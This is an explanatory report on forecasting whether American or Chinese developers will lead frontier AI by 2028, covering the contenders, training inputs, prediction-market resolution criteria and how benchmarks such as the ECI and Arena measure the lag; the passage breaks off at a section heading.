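# Forecasting who will lead frontier AI by 2028: rival scenarios, their indicators and their probabilities

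## The contenders and what they compete with

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. About ten companies, five American and five Chinese, build such models or come close. Every few weeks a new release leads people to argue again about which company and which country is ahead, and forecasters also debate who will lead in 2028. Governments write chip rules and companies invest in data centres years before the results show, so both already act on some guess about who will have the most capable systems by then.

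In December 2026 the American developers hold the frontier, and the Chinese ones trail by a number of months that analysts dispute. (A developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier or near-frontier models.)

### The ten developers

A flagship is the strongest model that a developer has released. The leading laboratories also have stronger ones that they have not.

| Developer | Country | Flagship in early December 2026 |
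|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | United States | Grok 4 series; Grok 4.8 still to come |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao Seed 2.1 |

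Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the front, with xAI and Meta behind them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has yet to release its next flagship model. On 6 December Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, could find no official date, price or benchmark result for it, only a teaser image with a pale "9" that one user of X took to mean 9 December. Asked how the model compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good". In September, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), he had placed Grok 4.7 level with the older Claude Opus 5 and predicted that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Musk's predictions about his own products deserve little weight, but his admission that a model is worse than a rival's deserves more because it runs against his interest.

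Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the announcement of 12 October, presents the model as a leader on "personal and professional agents", meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. This is a narrower claim than leadership in general capability.

All but two of the newest Chinese flagships date from the autumn. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored above both Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2. By 5 November, Moonshot had made Kimi K3.1 Pro an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

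Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, used to give away its flagship Qwen models, but it is keeping Qwen4-Max closed and charging $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) repeats Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beats both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. Fable 5.1 was already one version old when Alibaba made the comparison.

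Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.4 in late November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) describes a model that handles images as well as text and is available first to subscribers of Zhipu's coding service.

The two exceptions are DeepSeek and ByteDance. DeepSeek's regularly updated release list (2025) dates the finished version of V4-Pro to 13 August 2026. Since then, DeepSeek has upgraded only its cheaper Flash line, most recently on 17 October. ByteDance, which created TikTok, launched Seed 2.1 on 23 June. *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) put it level with GPT-5.5, which would not remain OpenAI's best model for much longer. Seed 2.1 seems to be ByteDance's latest general-purpose flagship, though the company updates its models often and with little notice. It may follow with a larger one. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed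 foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes a model that, if the plans are real, would be about twice the size of Qwen4-Max.

Ten is only a convenient number. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook models including one from Xiaomi, a company best known for its phones.

### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very large network of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, a program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. After trillions of tokens, the model has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on selected examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts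 tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Grok 4.8 gives some idea of how long a model can take to train and release, and how far the schedule can slip. In mid-September Musk expected training to finish that week. On 10 November the model had only just moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Musk blamed part of the delay on xAI's replacement of two widely used software packages with its own C and C++ code. A limited rollout was due next, followed by a week or two of polishing, and that window has now passed.

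Developers can also repeat the later stages of training without repeating pretraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is the July model Kimi K3 with further training. Counting releases therefore overstates the number of expensive pretraining runs.

After training a model, the developer has to run it for users, which is called inference, and every answer takes chip time. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million new input tokens for V4.1-Flash at off-peak hours and twice that at peak hours. The $0.003 rate is for text the system has already processed. Such text adds up quickly when an agent rereads the same program files hundreds of times.

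Training and inference draw largely on the same chips. Revenue from customers funds a lab's next model, but serving them uses chips that could train it, and a popular model can use up the supply. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand for Kimi K3 had pushed its capacity close to the limit, according to a headline that ran beside *字节跳动发布Seed Audio 1.0音频创作模型* (2026), a notice on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

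### What goes in

The scarcest input is compute, meaning the chips and processing power used to train and run models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and a few factories in Taiwan make most of them. US and allied export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, along with some remote access to the chips. China is responding by building its own. In August Zhipu announced that its smaller model GLM-5.3-Flash runs entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips, a claim that a Chinese state news portal repeated in *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). The announcement concerns running the model. Training a frontier model on Chinese chips would be a harder test, because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks.

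Better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. On its Kimi product site, Moonshot credits K3 to two methods of its own for moving information through the network. Zhipu says that similar changes let it sell GLM-5.3-Flash at about a fortieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8, with an equal score on the Artificial Analysis index. But the price may not reflect Zhipu's costs, since a company that wants market share can sell at a loss.

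Data means text, code, images and, increasingly, tasks with answers that a program can check. A developer can also get data from a competitor through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets a follower learn from worked answers that somebody else paid to produce. But ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly rejects distillation even though this has left the company's models behind those of its peers, according to DoNews' *字节Seed*, a running list of headlines about ByteDance's model team.

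The same list shows that more than 70 people left that team in the year to April 2026, 30 of them for a single competitor, Tencent. A few hundred researchers at each company know how to make large training runs work. Much of that knowledge is unpublished, and they take it with them when they move.

Money can buy most of the other inputs. DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October at a valuation of $74 billion, according to a headline beside DoNews' *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 4K视频生成模型*. Its revenue was then running at about $1 billion a year, so the investors were paying for what they expect DeepSeek to become. Electricity takes the longest to obtain. The largest AI data centres need around a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and a new power plant or grid connection can take longer to build than the data centre.

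### From DeepSeek R1 to the autumn of 2026

The United States started with a long lead over China. In October 2022 it introduced its first export controls on advanced AI chips, and a few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some experts then put the lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Chow writes for the *South China Morning Post*, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the ten contenders.

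On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of this kind only four months earlier. Chow says the US lead shrank from years to months around this time, and attributes the change to better algorithms and a deliberate Chinese strategy of "fast following".

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. For a while, the public could not use the strongest known model. In the same month, Meta introduced the first of its Muse models and DeepSeek previewed V4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls its model a first step in scaling up.

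Chinese models advanced quickly over the summer. In June Zhipu's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the world's top three on a major benchmark (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*). In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very recent, on the Artificial Analysis ranking (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China's lag, usually put at six to eight months, had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". He was judging released models, within days of K3's launch. By November Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced the models that K3 had nearly caught.

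K3 unsettled Washington anyway. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Fedasiuk told Chow. Chow lists three questions that K3 left open: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

In September 2026, the month Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, Chan and Castillo (2026) reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that the United States was still ahead in model capabilities and research, but that China was catching up despite restrictions on the best chips and the machines that make them. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told them that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Because the chip restrictions are government policy, a forecast for 2028 has to consider how the two presidents and their successors may trade them away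 or tighten them, as well as what the companies build.

### Why 2028

Several forecasters and companies expect transformative AI by about 2028, meaning systems that would change the economy and research on the scale of an industrial revolution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Earlier that year, Anthropic told the White House that it expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Musk was vaguer about timing. When asked in September how close Grok 4.8 would come to artificial general intelligence, he replied that Grok 5 would be artificial general intelligence.

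Altman, Musk and Anthropic all raise money on such expectations, which is a reason to give their dates less weight. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who have no model to sell, forecast a similar period.

The choice of 2028 matters most if automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors, arrives by then. Whoever has it first could use it to pull further ahead, and the 2028 ranking might last. If it arrives later, 2028 has no special importance, because a developer that is a few months behind in December can be ahead by spring.

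## Deciding what would count as leading in 2028

Nobody can check a forecast about AI leadership unless the forecaster specifies in advance what would make it true. These rules are called resolution criteria, and one undefined word can make them ambiguous. The word "perform" caused this problem in a bet on the Super Bowl, and "leading in AI" is a good deal vaguer. In February 2026 traders on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, put more than $47.3 million into a market on who would perform at the game. The rapper Cardi B danced during the half-time show, but it was unclear whether she was singing. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi found it ambiguous whether this was a "performance" and settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents to holders of Yes and 74 cents to holders of No.

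### Whose lead, and in what

The forecast can be about which country leads or which developer leads. Governments set export controls and energy policy for whole countries, so they usually want to know which country will lead. The leading country also changes less often, since the lead can pass between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google several times in a year without leaving the United States. But companies train the models and decide who may use them, so a forecast about developers is more useful to a customer, an investor or a safety regulator. The probabilities for countries and developers can be very different. If three American developers each had a 30% chance of leading, the United States would have a 90% chance, even though each developer would probably not be the leader.

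Forecasters also have to decide which kind of lead they mean. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, describes four: intelligence (who develops the most capable models), domestic adoption (who makes best use of AI at home), global distribution (whose AI the rest of the world runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval). Anthropic puts intelligence first because it expects capability to drive military power and sales. It has an interest in that ranking, since it sells one of the strongest models and uses the essay to argue for tighter chip controls on its Chinese competitors. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely.

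JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that the US government has chosen to compete on frontier capability and the Chinese government on deployment at scale, so each country could end 2028 ahead by its own standard. The summer of 2026 offered a small early example. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 behind two Claude models on the Vals Index, one of several model rankings. Meanwhile, China had signed up 29 founding members for WAICO, its new international AI organisation. Chatham House counts all 29 as countries of the Global South.

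The best model is the easiest front for a forecaster to work with, because several organisations publish comparable scores within weeks of a release. Use at home is closer to what matters economically, but surveys define use differently. Use abroad is a better indicator of influence, though it is hard to count because anyone can run an open-weight model on a private machine. Political resilience might matter most in a crisis, but it has no agreed measure, and Anthropic names it and then sets it aside. It makes sense to forecast the best model and ask about adoption separately, because an index combining all four would mostly reflect the weights its designer chose.

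### Which models, when, and by how much

Counting unreleased models would suit a forecaster who cares about automated AI research, since a developer could use a model for that research long before releasing it. But outsiders cannot test unreleased models. A question on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, covers many of the predictions in *AI 2027* but leaves out whether OpenAI has a secret model helping with its research, because the question's creator considered that impossible to resolve accurately.

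Claude Mythos Preview had a restricted release in April, so whether it counts depends on the rule. A rule that counts models "available to the public" excludes it, while one that counts any model with an independent test score might include it. The second rule makes the result depend on which models the tester can access. Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* had this weakness, because a Chinese developer could announce a winning score on that mathematics test, but it would not count until the research group Epoch AI had verified it.

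"By 2028" can mean 1 January or 31 December of that year. Those dates are a year apart, which is longer than the average seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. The earlier date gives planners an answer sooner, but the later one leaves more time for new data centres and changes in export rules to affect models, and includes more of the period in which some forecasters expect automated AI research.

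A lead on a single day is simple to check but depends heavily on the release calendar. Counting a lead on any day of the year gives challengers many chances to qualify. If a challenger had an independent 5% chance of briefly taking first place each month, its chance of doing so at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A sustained lead is better evidence of strength, provided the rule specifies a number of days. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* asks whether a Chinese laboratory will top "a major leaderboard" and stay there long enough to change market perception, but reasonable people could disagree about whether that had happened.

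Small leads may be noise. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to put models on one scale, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% confidence interval with each score. In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), a gap of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, combining the lower half of o3's interval with the upper half of Gemini's in quadrature gives an uncertainty of about 3.2 points in that gap. It is therefore reasonable to call any gap under 3 points a tie. Three points is about 11 weeks of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

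The top two models of late 2026 would tie under this rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable leads at its maximum setting and ties one setting lower. Users still reacted mostly negatively to Astra because, although it solves very hard problems, it often misjudges what they want.

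### Two hard cases

Suppose that a Chinese company trains the best model of 2028 on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. This is close to what already happens. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Epoch AI assigns a model to the country of the organisation that made it, so it would count the 2028 model as Chinese. That seems right, since the company holds the weights and decides who gets the model.

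The chips still affect how long such a lead would last. According to Anthropic, US export law in May covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had voted 369–22 in January to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill. Forecasters can cover the chips in a separate question. *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained*, on the forecasting platform Metaculus, assumes that a Chinese firm has trained a frontier model and asks whether it used mainly Chinese chips.

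The other hard case is a score that changes with the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, connects models to the games through two kinds of software, called harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% on the adapted one, at a cost of $19,000. The effort setting also affected the score, which was 38.6% on the standard harness at medium effort.

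The choice of harness now decides who is first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these results from December:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic leads with the standard harness, while OpenAI has a perfect score with an adapted one. The standard harness treats every developer alike, but OpenAI argues in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this harness held back GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better when it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI gains from this argument, though ARC Prize found a gap of similar importance in its own later runs. A forecaster who wants to compare models should specify the standard harness, and one who wants to know what the best available system can do should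 accept the adapted one. Either way, the forecasting question has to name the harness and the effort setting.

### How live questions define the best model

Most market questions on the "best AI model" rely on Arena (formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena), a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Kalshi has used it since at least 2024, when it filed a *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* with the US derivatives regulator for a market on Chinese models. Kalshi's *TOPAI* sets the terms for bets on a company, and its *TOPMODEL* sets the terms for bets on a single model. The crypto wallet Solflare displays a newer Kalshi market, *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*

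Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, uses Arena as well, in Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* and Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*. An earlier market survives as a copy, Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*. The terms differ more than the titles suggest:

| Market | Decided by | When | If there is a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
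| Kalshi: Chinese model above Google, Anthropic or OpenAI | Rank | Any daily check before the deadline | Not enough |
| Kalshi: a company is first | Rank | Any daily check before the deadline | Not enough |
| Kalshi: a model is first | Rank | 10:00 in New York on one date | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Solflare: Chinese model first in 2026 | Rank | Any time before 2027 | Enough only if all tied models are Chinese |
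| Polymarket: Chinese company first by 31 December | Score | Any time before the deadline | Not enough |
| Accrue: Chinese model first by 30 June | Score | By the deadline | Enough |
| Polymarket: best company at the end of 2026 | Score | End of 2026 | Alphabetical order as the last resort |

A model's rank on Arena is one plus the number of models that are statistically better, so several models can share first place. When they do, no company satisfies Kalshi's rule, whereas Polymarket would pick a winner by score, even if the lead were a fraction of a point. Polymarket's two questions on Chinese models treat an exact tie in opposite ways. Arena also offers style control, a correction for the length and formatting of answers. The markets on Chinese models for the end of 2026 turn it off, while Accrue's *Top AI model on April 24?* copies a Polymarket question that turns it on.

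Prediction markets also differ in how they define a company's nationality. Kalshi's 2024 terms count a company as Chinese if it was founded in China or has its headquarters there, while Polymarket considers headquarters, ownership and where the company operates. A start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore would count as Chinese under Kalshi's terms but perhaps not under Polymarket's. Kalshi's terms also don't specify whether the Chinese model must beat all three American companies or just one, and they don't cover xAI or Meta.

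Some questions use other measures. Kalshi settles its market on the best coding model with LiveBench, a set of automatically scored tests. For Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the person resolving the question can adjust the ECI scores if Epoch changes their meaning. The forecasting group Sentinel asks whether a Chinese model will reach 160 on the ECI by March 2027. A fixed threshold shows that a follower has reached a certain level, but the leader may have improved by then. The word "frontier" causes similar confusion. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* has already resolved Yes, although no Chinese model has ever led the ECI.

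### Three questions for 2028

*Which country will have the most capable released model on 31 December 2028?* The possible answers are the United States, China, another country or a tie. The answer will be based on the ECI as published on 31 January 2029, using each model's highest listed score. A model counts if, by 31 December, members of the public could use it, buy access to it or download it without individual approval. Its country is where its developer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, regardless of where the chips are or who made them. If the best models of the top two countries are less than 3 points apart, the result is a tie. If Epoch AI rescales the index, the margin for a tie becomes a fifth of the frontier's rise during 2028. If the index no longer exists, the Artificial Analysis index replaces it, and equal whole-number scores count as a tie. If neither exists,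 the question is void.

*Which developer will lead Arena for most of the second half of 2028?* The resolver checks the overall text leaderboard, with style control on, at noon UTC on each of the 184 days from 1 July to 31 December. The developer of the highest-scoring model wins that day, unless developers tie for the highest score, in which case nobody does. Subsidiaries count as part of their parent company. To lead, a developer must win more than half of the days on which the leaderboard is readable. If none does, the answer is "no sustained leader". If there are fewer than 120 readable days, the question is void. No minimum margin is required, because a lucky score is unlikely to last three months.

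*Which country will have the most capable model on 31 December 2028, released or not?* This question resolves a year later, on 31 December 2029. It counts every model that has an ECI score by then and finished training, apart from safety work, by the end of 2028. The developer's published documents establish when training finished, and three judges named in advance settle disputes by majority. The rules on nationality, ties and replacement indices are the same as for the question on released models. The result is only an approximation, because it leaves out models that are never released.

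In one hypothetical case, Google leads Arena from 1 July until 14 November 2028. The next day Alibaba releases a model trained in Malaysia on Nvidia chips. The model holds first place on Arena for the rest of the year and scores 5 points more than any other released model on the ECI. Anthropic finishes training a stronger model in October but keeps it internal until March 2029, when Epoch AI scores it 6 points above Alibaba's. China has the most capable released model, Google is the sustained leader with 137 days, and the United States has the most capable model overall. If a lead required a margin of 6 points instead of 3, the top released models would be tied.

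### Is there anything to win?

Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage, and objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. On this view, "who wins by 2028" is a bad question, because another country can soon take the lead and what a country does with its models may matter more than a few points on an index. The objection is weaker if automated AI research makes the 2028 ranking hard to change.

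Asking who leads on a given date makes sense even if the race has no finish line. The answer describes the position on that date, as a company's year-end accounts do, and asking again each year shows the trend. Even a temporary lead can matter. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to its hacking abilities.

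Asking only who leads leaves out the size of the lead. Anthropic's essay contrasts a 2028 in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead with one in which Chinese models are "only a few months behind". The United States has the best model in both. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month lead would equal 3.5 points, just enough to avoid a tie under the rules above. A forecaster would also have to ask how many months ahead the leader is to distinguish between Anthropic's two futures.

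## Measuring who leads now, and by how much

Estimates of the American lead over China range from about one month to nine, and can differ that much for a single model. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was five weeks behind the American frontier when it came out in July 2026. On the ECI, it was nine months behind by December, and Epoch AI did not yet seem to have scored anything better from China. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but they come from different tests and measure the lag on different dates.

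### Four ways to score a model

The ECI uses item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works for AI. Each model has a capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores change around that level. A model's expected score is then:

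score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI fits this curve to all the results at once, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2, models with capabilities of 155, 160, 174 and 180 should score 50%, 73%, 98% and 99%, respectively. The top two scores are so close that it takes a harder benchmark to tell those models apart.

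This method doesn't require every model to be run on the same tests, or anyone to decide by hand how much each test counts. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores shift as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7 between two of Epoch AI's 2026 data sets, although the model had not changed.

Arena turns its users' votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons between them. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7%, from ratings of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. That is a gap of 39 points, so users should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

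The 2.7% lead is nearly meaningless because Elo ratings have no true zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6%, but users would still prefer the American answer 56% of the time. Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% is no easier to convert into months, because a percentage doesn't show how fast scores are rising.

Artificial Analysis's index is a weighted average of test results. Version 5, launched on 27 October, gave a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). An average is easy to understand, but somebody has to pick the weights, and the firm replaces tests as models become too good for them. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 retired tests and versions of tests.

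The index switched to version 5 four days after Kimi K3.1 Pro launched. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model had entered the old version in fourth place with 55 points, 3 behind the leader and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On version 5 it scored 46, against 57 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Its gap to the leader therefore grew from 3 points to 12, although no model had changed.

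Three tests explain most of the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5:

| Test in version 5 | Weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (hard exam questions) | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 points |

Together they account for about 8.5 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and command-line use, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which the older Kimi K3 had rated above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's models are much closer to the frontier in coding and office tasks than in science, so the size of the gap depends on how much science the index contains.

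The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the American frontier in its own evaluations. The Epoch Capabilities Index supports that figure, which is useful because a US agency has some interest in finding an American lead. The April preview of DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 149.2 on the index, just under the 150 that GPT-5 had reached eight and a half months earlier.

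That estimate is fair for DeepSeek but too high for China as a whole. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before the V4 preview, scored 151.0. The first American model above that level, Gemini 3 Pro, was five months old at the time. Treating DeepSeek as representative of China, perhaps because of R1's fame, would have overstated the American lead by more than three months.

CAISI also tests dangerous skills that general indices mostly leave out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers joint work with Britain's AI Security Institute. It includes ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a software vulnerability into a complete working attack. The reported cyber scores were 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for a leading American model. A government worried about hacking would learn more from these scores than from an overall rank.

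### Turning scores into months

The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present capability. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Most published figures measure the backward-looking gap, because it can be calculated from scores and dates alone, while the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

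Even the backward-looking gap is hard to measure, because models arrive one at a time and rarely have equal scores. DeepSeek R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, released 130 days earlier, had scored 136.6, and its o1, released 34 days earlier, had scored 142.7. R1 was therefore about one month behind if compared with o1, or four months behind if compared with o1-mini. scaling01 reports both figures as a range, and adds an estimate from smooth trend lines drawn through the two countries' best models.

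The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a new scale designed for comparisons over time. The first model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's level had been Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November and 93 days old on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) misread the 93 days as the time Moonshot had needed to catch up. Moonshot had needed 52 days, counting to Kimi's launch on 23 October, when customers could already use the model.

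In Epoch AI's record, which is the longest, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. A Mozilla report gives a shorter lag of four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla has long campaigned for open-source software, so it has reason to like that result, but four months is within Epoch AI's range.

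### Kimi K3 as a worked example

The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points and third place. scaling01 then worked out how far China was behind on that index and on the ECI:

| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| American model just below Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February |
| First American model above Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March |
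| Backward-looking gap | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Gap between the two countries' trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Chinese models overtake American ones | Late 2027 | Never, on these trends |

The brackets are just the ages of the neighbouring models when K3 came out. Fable 5 was 37 days old (1.2 months) and GPT-5.3 Codex was 161 days old (5.3 months).

The two results differ mainly because the indices test different things. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems, K3's strongest areas, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July. K3 was also one of the two best models at writing fast code for AI chips. But it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI. The ECI also adjusts for difficulty, whereas a weighted average counts a point on an easy test the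 same as a point on a hard one.

The crossover also occurs because Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had been rising faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, and the two lines must meet if those trends continue. Part of the difference could be an artefact, because the index stops at 100 and the leader has less room to improve. When scaling01 stretched the scale near its ends to check for this, Moonshot and Z.ai were still improving faster. On the ECI, which has no ceiling, the American line rises at least as fast as the Chinese one, partly because of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, so the lines never meet.

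Artificial Analysis' figures have since moved closer to the ECI's. Its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* records that the September tests lowered K3's score from 57 to 44, with Claude Opus 5 at 51. On the Progress Index, Raschka puts K3 95 days behind on the day its weights came out. This is about twice the lag scaling01 found on the July index, partly because it is counted to the release of the weights instead of the launch. The ECI figure seems the better guide to general capability, though the July index was a reasonable guide to how useful K3 would be to a programmer.

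Epoch AI has since given K3 an official ECI score of 157.3. scaling01 had used a preliminary score of 155.5, based on the few benchmark results then available, and had also estimated 158.3 by converting K3's Artificial Analysis score. The official score still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), so the estimated lag remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. Linear interpolation between those two models puts K3 4.9 months behind, slightly less than scaling01's central estimate of 5.3.

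The margin of error matters more than this correction. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The first American model to match K3 would be GPT-5.2 Pro, from seven months before, at the bottom of that interval, or GPT-5.5 Pro, from less than three months before, at the top. The scores are therefore too uncertain to support lags published to a decimal place.

### Why eight points can be four months or seven

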